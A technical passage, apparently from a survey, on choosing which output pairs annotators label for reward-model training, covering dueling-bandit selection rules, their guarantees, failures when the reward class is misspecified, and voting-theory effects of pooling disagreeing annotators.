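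Suppose a prompt has four outputs, with plausible rewards of 2 to 3 for A, 1.5 to 2.8 for B, −1 to 0 for C and −2 to 1 for D. Here u and l are the upper and lower ends of each range. Melikidze and colleagues adapt InfoMax, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB from earlier work on dueling bandits to choose pairs of outputs. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) introduces a newer rule, GINOP.

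| Rule | How it picks the pair | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | Largest σ(u_i − l_j) − σ(l_i − u_j), the width of the range for the win probability | C and D |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Highest random draw, then redraw until a different output is highest | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | The output with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then the rival against which that chance is lowest | A and B |
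| GINOP | Largest sum of the two estimated rewards plus the width of the range for their difference | A and B |

InfoMax ignores quality and picks the two worst outputs, because the result of that comparison is the least certain. The other rules compare the two likely winners. GINOP's bonus is zero for comparing an output with itself, which makes the rule less likely to choose such a pair. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first chooses the output with the highest estimated reward, then a challenger that could plausibly be better. This procedure also compares A with B.

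All of these rules take little compute when each output has a simple range, as it does with an ensemble. GINOP and the rule from Zhang and colleagues also work for an arbitrary reward class, but they then require searching over every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. That search could take a great deal of compute for a large neural network.

The bandit objective discourages showing people bad outputs, which makes sense when those people are customers. Scheid and colleagues point out that having a paid annotator compare two bad answers harms nobody. Developers may therefore not need this restriction when they collect labels.

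### Largest predicted gap

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for finding pairs with very different rewards. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest σ(u_i − l_j), the highest plausible probability that one output beats the other. In the four-output example, it compares A with D. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling picks the output with the highest value in one random draw, then draws again and compares it with the output that has the lowest value. In the same example, it would pick A about three times as often as B in the first draw, and C and D equally often in the second.

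DeltaUCB is motivated by the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two outputs matters more for training than how good either one is. A simpler way to find a large difference is to have a judge score every output and keep the best and the worst. With the 30 outputs per prompt in ActiveUltraFeedback, that takes 30 judgements. DeltaUCB needs judgements only for the two outputs it chooses, although the developer still has to generate all 30.

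### Near-ties or large gaps?

The next table gives scores for the three pairs from the start of the section. The scores use the ensemble's variance in place of zᵀF⁻¹z and one standard deviation as the half-width of each interval. For DeltaUCB, each model's predicted gap is also assumed to be split evenly between the two outputs.

| Rule | Score | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | Size of the average gap (lowest wins) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
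| Disagreement | Standard deviation of the gap | 0.08 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| Information gain | Bits | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| D-optimal, one label | ln(1 + σ′ × variance) | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| Remaining uncertainty | Standard deviation minus average gap | 0.08 | 1.63 | −2.84 |
| DeltaUCB | Average gap plus standard deviation | 0.08 | 1.63 | 3.16 |

Information gain and D-optimality give Q similar scores. Its information gain is 0.32 bits, and half its D-optimal score, converted to bits, is 0.37. The two values would be equal if the belief and the answers were Gaussian. DeltaUCB's choice of R depends on how much weight it gives to uncertainty. It would pick Q instead if the interval extended more than about 2.04 standard deviations either side of the average.

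The first five rules in the table are meant to learn the reward function, but labeling a pair like R reveals little about that function, even when the model is badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this saturation. Suppose the true reward gap is 5 and the model predicts 8. The true win probability is 99.3% and the predicted one is 99.97%, so annotators would have to label the pair many times to reveal the error. The KL divergence between the two probabilities is 0.014. If the true gap is 0 and the model predicts 3, the error in the gap is still 3, but the divergence is 0.86, about 60 times as large.

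Someone training a policy on the labelled pairs, by contrast, needs labels that usually favour the better output. If the true gap is 0.1, the better output wins only 52.5% of the time, so almost half the labels favour the worse one. With a gap of 3, about 95% of the labels favour the better output. Melikidze and colleagues therefore argue that large gaps give a less noisy training signal. They found that Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB located good outputs but often paired two good ones, which left the policy little to learn from.

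Labeling a near-tie can be the best choice for improving the reward model but a poor one for improving the policy. The two goals don't always require different pairs, though. Melikidze and colleagues report that DeltaUCB also did well when they trained a separate reward model on its labels. Those labels came from a language model that scored each output separately, so the results may not hold for people who compare two outputs directly.

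ADPO trains on both kinds of pair. Humans label the near-ties, and the model labels the pairs with large gaps. In tests by Ji and colleagues, ADPO's advantage over ordinary DPO disappeared without the model's labels.

### Diversity and coverage

Developers usually send out pairs for labeling in batches, and choosing the 500 highest-scoring pairs can waste most of a batch. If the pool contains 50 near-copies of Q, all of them score highly, but the first few labels provide most of the information that the rest would. Biyik and colleagues note that finding the best possible batch is intractable because it requires considering every combination of answers that people might give. A batch of 20 pairs has about a million such combinations.

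D-optimal design reduces the problem because it updates F with each chosen pair before scoring the next. With the predicted gap held at zero, the first copy of Q scores 0.51, the second 0.34 and the third 0.25. These updates don't require labels, so the rule can choose a whole batch at once.

Other rules add diversity explicitly. Biyik and colleagues use a determinantal point process, which selects a set of items with probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix built from their similarities. For two equally informative queries with similarity s between 0 and 1, the determinant is proportional to 1 − s², so two identical queries never appear in the same batch. A pure coverage rule spreads the queries across the feature space without using the reward model. This avoids duplicates but uses labels on pairs whose result is already obvious.

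### What the guarantees assume

Scheid and colleagues bound the simple regret, which is the largest reward lost on any prompt by picking the output that the learned model ranks first. Their argument starts from an inequality for the error in a predicted gap:

|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V × √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V = Σ z zᵀ over the labelled pairs.

Here θ* is the true parameter vector, and ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V is the error in the estimate, weighted most heavily in the directions with the most labels. The inequality depends on linear rewards, because it uses this one error to bound the error on every pair, including unlabelled ones. With T labels and d features, an optimal design keeps the square root below about √(d/T). The error in the estimate is of order √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying the two gives a regret of order d/√T, so halving the regret takes four times as many labels.

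Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on d/√T in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The constants differ widely, from about 0.0017 in the lower bound to about 30 in the upper one. The theorem also requires at least d² labels (about 17 million with 4,096 features) and access to the whole pool in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary can choose them, no selection rule can guarantee that the regret goes to zero.

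Ji and colleagues prove a bound on the number of labels needed by APPO, the theoretical version of ADPO. APPO collects a label only when the uncertainty √(zᵀV⁻¹z) exceeds a threshold of about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest reward gap, across all prompts, between the best output and a worse one. (V now includes a small starting term that makes it invertible.) Below the threshold, the possible error is smaller than Δ, so the chosen output must be the best one. Each label reduces the uncertainty in its direction, so pairs can exceed a threshold Γ only about d/Γ² times in total. Substituting Δ/√d for Γ gives about d²/Δ² labels, however many prompts arrive. Δ must be known in advance, as must a lower limit on the slope of the formula that turns reward gaps into probabilities. Ji and colleagues say that the proof does not extend to ADPO, which replaces this measure of uncertainty with the gap predicted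 by a neural network.

For near-tie selection, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives a label bound that depends on the particular pool. The aim is to predict the likelier winner of every pair in the pool, and the main term is proportional to

ρ* = min over designs of max over pairs of zᵀF⁻¹z / (zᵀθ*)²,

where F is the Fisher information per label at θ*. A pair needs many labels if its gap is uncertain and close to zero. The algorithm begins with a G-optimal warm-up. In each later round it drops the pairs whose estimated gaps are clearly different from zero, halves the margin for deciding this, and designs the next queries for the pairs that remain. At the end it collects a fresh label for every query from these later rounds and fits the final reward model to the fresh labels alone. It does so because the confidence interval is valid only if earlier answers did not influence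 the choice of queries in the data being fitted.

Ignoring logarithms, the bound's main term is within a constant factor of the number of labels any method needs. That factor is about 2.8 if no true gap exceeds 3, but about 2,750 if gaps can reach 10. The other terms can be much larger than the main one. For 100 pairs with ten features and 95% confidence, the formula for the warm-up alone gives more than two million labels, so the bound is useful for comparing designs but not for setting a label budget.

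The bound covers this multi-round algorithm but not the simpler greedy rule, which the paper analyses only in one special case. In that case, there are d pairs that share no features, and the gap is 1 on every pair except one, where it is a small ε. A rule that uses only interval widths needs about d/ε² labels because it treats all the pairs alike, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. The analysis excludes exact ties, because if ε were zero, neither output would be more likely to win.

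Two of the 2026 papers on dueling bandits, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, do not assume that rewards are linear. Ben Yahmed and colleagues note that earlier bounds for linear rewards grow with the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope, σ′. This inverse exceeds 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5. Both papers remove this factor from the main term of the bound for general reward classes. They still assume that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward class contains the true reward.

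These proofs use the Bradley–Terry assumption to convert an error in a probability into an error in a reward, which requires knowing the curve that connects the two. They use realisability to ensure that the residual y − σ(zᵀθ*) averages zero on every pair, where y is 1 if the first output wins and 0 otherwise. (For a general class, the true reward gap replaces zᵀθ*.) The errors then cancel out whichever pairs the rule selects. If no parameter vector gives a zero average on every pair, a rule that keeps returning to the same pairs adds up the same error each time. The computed confidence intervals still shrink with every label, but possibly around the wrong value.

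## How do selection rules fail when no reward model in the class fits?

Unlike random selection, a selection rule uses the reward model fitted to the existing labels to choose which pairs people label next. If that model is wrong, the rule may never choose the pairs whose labels would correct the error.

### Queries that never reach the error

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which the items lie in four groups on the number line. The learner must choose a threshold, predicting minus below it and plus above it.

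| Group, left to right | Share of items | True label | Threshold in the middle of group 3 | Threshold between groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Minus | Right | Right |
| 2 | 5% | Plus | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | 5% | Minus in the left half, plus in the right half | Right | Wrong on the left half |
| 4 | 45% | Plus | Right | Right |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner labels a few random items, fits a threshold, and then follows the smallest-gap rule from the previous section, always labeling the item closest to the current threshold. Ten random items miss both small groups 35% of the time. When that happens, the first threshold and the next query both fall in group 3. The new label moves the threshold slightly, but the threshold and all later queries stay in group 3. The learner ends up with an error of 5%, twice the lowest possible, however many labels it collects.

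The final threshold has zero error on the labelled data, including the examples chosen at random at the start, so this error does not reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen with preference pairs. Suppose every pair offers one answer with a worked example and one without. The reward model gives the worked example a bonus of s(d − t), where d is the difficulty of the question and s and t are fitted parameters, so it predicts that people want the example on questions harder than t. People don't want it on the easiest 45% of questions, but they do want it on the next 5%, which look simple but which people often get wrong. In the 5% after that, they want it only on the harder half, and they always want it on the hardest 45%. If the first labels come only from the easiest and hardest questions, t falls in the second of these 5% groups, and the smallest-gap rule selects only pairs from that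 group for annotators to compare. The reward model keeps wrongly scoring the answer without the example higher on every deceptively simple question.

A larger random sample at the start makes this less likely. Fifty random labels miss a group containing 5% of the pairs about 8% of the time, and they almost never miss one containing 20%. Many small errors are harder to catch. If twenty such groups each contain 1% of the pairs, fifty random labels will miss about twelve of them. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in high dimensions because there are more places where an overlooked group could be.

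### Discarding the best reward

A learner can keep a set of candidate models instead of a single fit, and drop each one that a label contradicts. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a version by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner in which items arrive one at a time and the learner requests a label only when the remaining candidates would label the item differently. If one candidate is always right, no label can remove it, and the learner can need very few labels. To find a threshold on a line, for example, binary search needs about 20 labels where random selection needs a million. But if even the best candidate makes mistakes, the learner can drop it after a single label.

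In the four-group example, a minus label from the left half of group 3 removes every threshold to its left, including the best one. The remaining thresholds all predict minus for group 2, so the learner never queries that group. If a plus label from group 2 arrives first, it removes the thresholds to its right and keeps the best one. Group 2 is twice as large as the left half of group 3, so the learner loses the best threshold in one run out of three.

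Some methods for teaching robots use each answer to eliminate all the weight vectors that predicted the other winner. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) calls earlier methods of this kind "highly vulnerable to false preference data". Ordinary disagreement between annotators can make strict elimination fail even when the class contains the true reward. If annotators pick the better output 73% of the time on every pair, the chance that ten labels all agree with the true reward is only 4%.

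The usual fix is to keep candidates that make some errors. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, keep every candidate whose average loss is within a certain margin of the lowest, and prove that this retains the best candidate with high probability. The proof needs loss estimates free of sampling bias, which they obtain by weighting the labels. In the four-group example, as Dasgupta explains, such a learner would still be considering all the thresholds between the outer groups. Those thresholds disagree about group 2, so the learner would request labels for it.

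Allowing slack makes elimination slow, at least in theory. With losses between 0 and 1, a thousand candidate reward models and 95% confidence, the slack is 0.50 after 1,000 items and still 0.057 after 100,000. That is too large to distinguish an error of 5% from one of 2.5%.

### Certainty without accuracy

A Bayesian learner doesn't discard candidates outright, but their probabilities can shrink until the effect is the same. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the calculation, building on statistical work by Berk (1966) and others. For two candidate reward functions r₁ and r₂, after n labels,

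ln(odds of r₁ against r₂) ≈ ln(prior odds) + n[K(r₂) − K(r₁)], where K(r) = Σ w_ij KL(p_ij‖q_ij(r)).

The fit minimises the weighted sum K. The odds in favour of the candidate closer to the truth under the query distribution grow exponentially with the number of labels, even if both candidates are far from the truth.

Suppose output a beats output b 60% of the time, and the only two candidate reward models predict 70% and 80%. Their KL divergences from the truth are 0.023 and 0.105 nats. If the models start out equally likely, 100 labels of this pair give odds of about 3,700 to 1 in favour of the model that predicts 70%. The expected information gain from another label falls from 0.01 bits to about 0.00001 bits. A rule based on information gain will then select other comparisons, although the favoured model's prediction is still ten percentage points too high.

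The computed uncertainty measures how much the candidate reward models disagree, so an error they all share doesn't increase it. Ensembles have the same weakness, including those that, like the one in ActiveUltraFeedback, train small heads on one frozen language model. If two answers differ only in a date that one of them gets wrong, and the frozen features are identical for both, every head gives the two answers the same reward. Training more heads, or starting them from different random values, can't create disagreement.

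For this pair, the feature difference z is zero. Ensemble disagreement, information gain and the D-optimal score are therefore zero too, so rules based on them give no reason to select it, even if people choose the correct date 95% of the time. The smallest-gap rule ranks the pair first. It can keep requesting labels for the pair without changing the reward model, because each label moves the parameters in proportion to z. Real features are seldom exactly identical, and how often they are close enough to cause these failures is an empirical question.

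### When the fit and the queries determine each other

Let w(r) be the share of labels that each pair receives when the current reward function is r, and let r(w) be the function that minimises the log loss under those shares. If the process settles down, and w(r) varies smoothly near the limit, the limit has to satisfy

r = r(w(r)).

The best-in-class reward is r(w) with w set to the target distribution. Nothing in the equation requires the two to be the same.

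The four-group example has two such resting points. If the threshold is in the middle of group 3, the nearest items on its left are minus and the nearest on its right are plus, so new labels don't move it. The same is true of the threshold between groups 1 and 2. Only the threshold between groups 1 and 2 is the best in the class, and the initial random sample can decide which one the learner reaches. The rule can also create a new resting point. In the earlier three-output example, the smallest-gap rule avoids pair 1–2 because its predicted gap is always twice the others, and splitting the remaining labels evenly between the other two pairs gives α = −0.30 instead of −0.43.

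Esponda and Pouzo developed a general theory of this kind of loop for economics. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the strategy is optimal given the belief, and the belief puts all its probability on the models closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, weighted by how often the strategy takes each action. They prove that if people's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

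In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, so revenue is 68 or 20. She believes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, which she has ruled out. If she always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the higher price and revenue of 100, so she wants to switch. If she always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts more revenue at 2, so she wants to switch back. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 on 35 out of 36 occasions and 10 on the other. She then believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, which wrongly implies that both prices bring in the same revenue.

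To apply this to labelling, we would replace "the strategy is optimal" with "the rule selects the pairs with the highest scores". Esponda and Pouzo's examples concern prices, taxes, teaching, monetary policy and trade, and nobody appears to have applied the equilibrium to preference queries. The analogy is limited because the monopolist wants revenue, while many selection rules choose pairs for the information they provide and so may leave a region once further comparisons there would add little.

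The rules closest to her situation are based on Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the current beliefs. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes Thompson sampling with two actions and two candidate models, either or both of which may be wrong. If the models recommend different actions, there are three possibilities.

| Which model fits the resulting data better? | Long-run result |
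|---|---|
| Each model, on data from the action it recommends | Belief settles on one model, partly by chance |
| The same model, whichever action is taken | Belief settles on that model |
| Each model, on data from the action the other recommends | Belief never settles |

If we read an action as a type of pair to label, the top row means that two developers with the same annotators and the same selection rule could end up with different reward models. In the bottom row, the learned reward depends on when the developer stops labelling. Dai and colleagues argue that with many candidate models, the learner's beliefs should usually settle on one or a few of them. Their learner observes numerical rewards with Gaussian noise, so the exact conditions would have to be rederived for pairwise comparisons.

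The frequencies of choices can settle even when the individual choices keep changing. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows this for some earlier economic examples.

Learning with a wrong model can also lead to a harmless equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive tax but believes that the marginal rate is constant. She estimates that rate correctly at her chosen level of effort, so she works the right amount. If she instead treats the average rate as the marginal rate, she works too much. By analogy, a wrong reward model may be harmless if it is accurate on the comparisons that matter later.

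### Varying the misfit and the assumed noise

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) measured how active learning bias grows with the degree of misspecification. They defined misspecification as the average KL divergence between the truth and the best-fitting member of the class on the target distribution. They defined active learning bias as the percentage by which the log loss after adaptive selection exceeded the lowest loss the class could achieve.

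The first simulations used ordinary regression to fit a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic to data from a quadratic curve. Inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 100, and either an information-gain rule or random selection picked 100 points in each of 1,000 experiments. For the quadratic and cubic models, both methods reached the same loss, but the information-gain rule reached it faster. For the straight line, the information-gain rule ended up with a higher loss than random selection.

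When the model is a straight line, the formula for information gain always ranks a point at one end of the range highest, so the rule never selects points in the middle. If the true curve is quadratic, a line through its two ends has six times the mean squared error of the best line. The choice of points here doesn't depend on the answers, so a selection rule can do harm without any feedback loop.

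Across the simulations, greater misfit went with greater bias. The same pattern appeared when they fitted a quadratic to a cubic curve.

They then raised the model's assumed noise from 100 to 1,000. (The paper calls these figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another.) The largest misfit fell from 4.44 to 1.85, and the bias disappeared. The bias also disappeared when they repeated this experiment with the points chosen under the lower noise setting, so nearly all the improvement came from the wider spread of the model's predictions rather than from better-chosen points. The result is therefore less impressive than it first looks, because the same error in the average prediction adds less to the log loss when the assumed noise is higher.

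Their second set of simulations is closer to preference learning. A simulated person chooses between a gamble and receiving nothing. The gamble pays G with probability p and otherwise costs L. The fitted model has one parameter, α, and predicts

P(gamble) = σ(ε[pG^α − (1 − p)L^α]),

where a smaller ε means noisier choices. When the simulated people followed this formula, both selection methods came close to the lowest possible loss, and the information-gain rule was faster. In the misspecified simulations, people distorted probabilities and gave losses up to twice as much weight as gains. After 100 choices from a pool of 200 gambles, averaged over 1,000 simulations, the information-gain rule had a systematically higher loss than random selection. More misfit generally meant more bias here too, but the relationship was weaker.

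The fitted model can't express people's dislike of losses, so it predicts a 50% chance of accepting an even gamble to win or lose $10, whatever the value of α. If α = 0.5, probabilities are undistorted and losses count double, the true chance is 17%. Because the model's prediction is the same for every α, the expected information gain from asking about this gamble is zero, and the rule gives no priority to the question that would most clearly expose the dislike of losses.

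Sloman and colleagues report that assuming noisier choices (ε = 0.1 instead of the true value of 1) also reduced the bias in the gamble simulations. In a separate classification test, it reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. They recommend it as a partial remedy, although it weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from the same data.

The remedy of assuming noisier annotators doesn't carry over directly to most reward models. In the Bradley–Terry model, it multiplies every reward gap by a number below 1, and a reward model that is free to set its own scale can cancel this by learning larger rewards. The assumption changes the fit only if something limits the size of the rewards, such as a prior or a penalty. In the gamble model, the formula itself limits them, because α can't rescale gains and losses freely.

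### When the failures do not occur

Some guarantees still hold if the misfit is small enough. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) proves one for a learner that keeps more candidate models than it would need if one of them were correct. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the size of the misfit, but the misfit must be no larger than the error the developer will accept. A developer who needs only a rough reward model can therefore tolerate more misfit than one who needs a precise model.

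A flexible class also helps, as it did with the cubic model in the regression simulations, but the rule still has to query the regions where the model could be wrong. Suppose the learner in the four-group example could fit any pattern of pluses and minuses. If its single best guess for group 2 is a confident minus, the smallest-gap rule never selects that group. Flexibility prevents this failure only when the learner's uncertainty stays high wherever it lacks labels. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that when a linear class doesn't fit, active learning can find nothing better than the best linear hypothesis.

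A selection rule can introduce sampling bias even when the pool is drawn from the target distribution, as in the four-group example, where the pool matches the target exactly. To prevent this bias, the labelled pairs have to match the target, or the developer has to correct for the difference. They match if the label budget covers the whole pool, but then there is nothing left to select. With 500 labels for 6,000 pairs, the rule can choose a sample that differs greatly from the pool. A rule can also give some weight to how representative each query is, though too little weight may not help. In a severely misspecified regression in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), a rule that weighted informativeness far above representativeness did worse than random selection.

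## What happens when annotators disagree with one another?

Developers usually pool labels from many people and fit one reward function to all of them. The pooled answers may not fit any single reward function, even if each annotator exactly follows her own, as in the Condorcet cycle described earlier. This can also happen without a cycle. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B at odds of nine to one, B to C at nine to one, and therefore A to C at 81 to one. The other half are indifferent among all three. Each half follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each, and A beats C 74% of the time. A single reward function that matched the first two figures would predict 84% for the third.

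When annotators disagree, the reward model lacks information about who gave each answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for information that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives. Examples include the annotator's identity and the labelling instructions. In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, half the labels record which response was more helpful and the other half record which was more harmless. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the question the annotator was answering.

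### The pooled fit as a voting rule

The result mentioned earlier from Siththaranjan and colleagues, that a fit to uniformly drawn pairs ranks outputs by average win rate, assumes unlimited labels and a separate reward for each output. Ranking by average win rate is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The proof uses the condition for minimising the weighted log loss. Setting the derivative for output i to zero gives

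Σ_j w_ij [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij] = 0,

so every output's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. With equal weights, w_ij cancels. If we also count each output as winning half the time against itself, the predicted average win rate is the same increasing function of r_i for every output. A higher reward therefore always goes with a higher win rate.

In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the identity to Zermelo's work on tournaments. They state the result for any distribution of outputs, as long as the two outputs in a pair are drawn independently from it. The win rate is measured against a random draw from that distribution, so changing the distribution can change the ranking.

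### A majority for A, with B in first place

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. If each pair is labelled equally often, the average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. The fitted reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority of annotators prefer A to B.

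| Share of labels on A–B, A–C and B–C | Fitted rewards of A and B (C is 0) | Predicted chance that A beats B (true value 60%) | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.24 and 1.55 | 42% | B |
| 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 50% | Tie |
| 47.5%, 47.5%, 5% | 0.59 and 0.36 | 56% | A |
| 50%, 50%, 0 | 0.41 and 0 | 60% | A |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.54 and 1.25 | 57% | A |

To check the tie, give A–B and A–C weight w each and B–C weight v, and let A and B both lead C by d. The conditions for A and B are

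w(0.5 − 0.6) + w(σ(d) − 0.6) = 0 and w(0.5 − 0.4) + v(σ(d) − 1) = 0.

The first gives σ(d) = 0.7, and the second then gives v = w/3. So B overtakes A only if B–C gets more than a third as many labels as each of the other pairs, or more than one seventh of all labels. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem gives the same threshold. Independent draws produce the weights at this threshold when A is drawn 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. A and B then both have an average win rate of 0.54.

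A developer would be most tempted to drop the B–C pair, since everyone agrees on it. Dropping it puts A first and leaves B and C tied, even though every annotator prefers B to C. They tie because the remaining labels only compare each of them with A, and each loses to A 60% of the time.

The smallest-gap rule also makes A the winner, but in a different way. After equal labelling, A–B has the smallest gap, at about 0.3. The rule keeps selecting that pair because the other two gaps never fall below A–B's. Once A–B has more than twice as many labels as each of the other pairs, A moves into first place and stays there.

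Either winner is defensible, since A would beat each rival in a majority vote and B is nobody's last choice. But the allocation of labels decides between them, and the developer may have chosen that allocation only to save money. Some developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks outputs by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote and would put A first here.

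Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, equal labelling would give win rates of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and the group would get its favourite, A.

### How much average utility can be lost?

A developer may care about average utility instead of win rates, so that strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of these users would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so a reward model learns to give that information low scores, even though it matters a great deal to the few who need it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons. But the fitted ranking does match the ranking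 by average utility when hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every output and that noise meets mild conditions.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and assume that she picks a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where a larger η means more consistent choices. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over populations. If each user answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

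(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

If users pick their worst output over their best 1% of the time, η is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

The bound comes from populations in which every comparison splits evenly. With η = 4.6, suppose 19% of users value output A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other output at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, and every pair splits about 50–50. A's average utility is 0.19 and every other output's is 0.08, but the labels don't reflect this difference. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to learners that choose pairs adaptively, so a better selection rule can't remove it.

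RLHF can do worse than this bound, by an amount that depends on how the pairs are drawn. Gölz and colleagues show that if the two outputs in a pair are independent draws and the policy can move freely, the distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 5.5 when η is 4.6. If the policy must stay near its base policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the draws within a pair are correlated, the distortion can be arbitrarily large for any η. Most selection rules produce correlated draws because they choose the second output based on the first.

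Three outputs, X, Y and Z, are enough to show the mechanism behind the exponential case, again with η = 4.6. For 95% of users, X is worth 0.22, Y is worth 0 and Z is worth 1. The other 5% value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. The base policy almost never produces Z, and the penalty for drifting from that policy keeps Z rare, so in practice training can only shift probability between X and Y. Averaged over all users, X is worth about four times as much as Y.

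When every pair is labelled equally often, the fit correctly ranks X above Y, since X beats Y about 70% of the time. But if Z appears 100 times as often as X or Y among the compared outputs, nearly all the evidence about X and Y comes from comparisons with Z. Y wins 5.9% of its comparisons with Z, and X wins 5.1%. The fit therefore ranks Y above X, and training moves the policy towards Y.

This construction depends on a large mismatch between the outputs people compare and the outputs the policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. They worry about Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to its votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

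They also find that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound however the pairs are drawn, provided every pair gets some labels. This method doesn't fit a reward function. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. It uses each pair's win rate directly, so extra labels on one pair make that win rate more precise without giving the pair more influence. In the A, B, C example, it picks A under every allocation that covers all three pairs. But with real language models, a developer still has to train a model to predict win rates for pairs that nobody compared, and that model can be misspecified too.

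### Near-duplicate outputs

A language model often gives the same answer several times in slightly different words. Each version enters the pool as a separate output, so the answer appears in more comparisons. In the voting example, suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often. If the pool contains three versions of A, one B and one C, A and B tie. Adding a fourth version of A makes A win, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

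Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates in general, and propose a weighted fit that is. They represent each output as a point in feature space and weight it by the share of that space closer to it than to any other output. They then multiply each pair's term in the loss by both outputs' weights. In their illustration, three outputs sit at corners of a square, and one of them has weight 0.375. When a near-copy of that output is added, the two versions have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, and the other weights change only slightly. The proof assumes that outputs close together in feature space have similar rewards for every annotator.

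Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic the standard fit scored highest from romance to art, but hardly changed the weighted fit. The researchers say this doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The result also depends on the feature space, which has to place two answers close together when, and only when, people would regard them as the same.

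The diversity rules described earlier, which keep near-copies out of a batch, partly do the same thing. If they reduce the number of versions of A, they too can change the winner.

### Close pairs and contested pairs

Near-tie selection collects the pairs on which a single label is least reliable. Chance and small systematic errors both have more influence on these labels. Suppose annotators favour longer answers by the equivalent of 0.3 units of reward. If the shorter answer is better by 0.1, it wins only 45% of the time, so the majority would favour the wrong answer even with unlimited labels. If it is better by 3, it still wins 94% of the time.

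Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, recommend pairing outputs by p(1 − p), which is largest when the predicted win probability p is 50%. They acknowledge that people find similar outputs harder to tell apart and weigh criteria differently. But their simulation gives every output one true value that all annotators share, so its favourable results don't cover annotators who value outputs differently.

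Annotators may split 50–50 because nobody cares, or because two equal groups have strong and opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that one answer per person can't distinguish these cases. A rule that prioritizes near-ties ranks both pairs equally high, so on a controversial topic it may use much of the label budget on questions that more labels from the same population will never settle.

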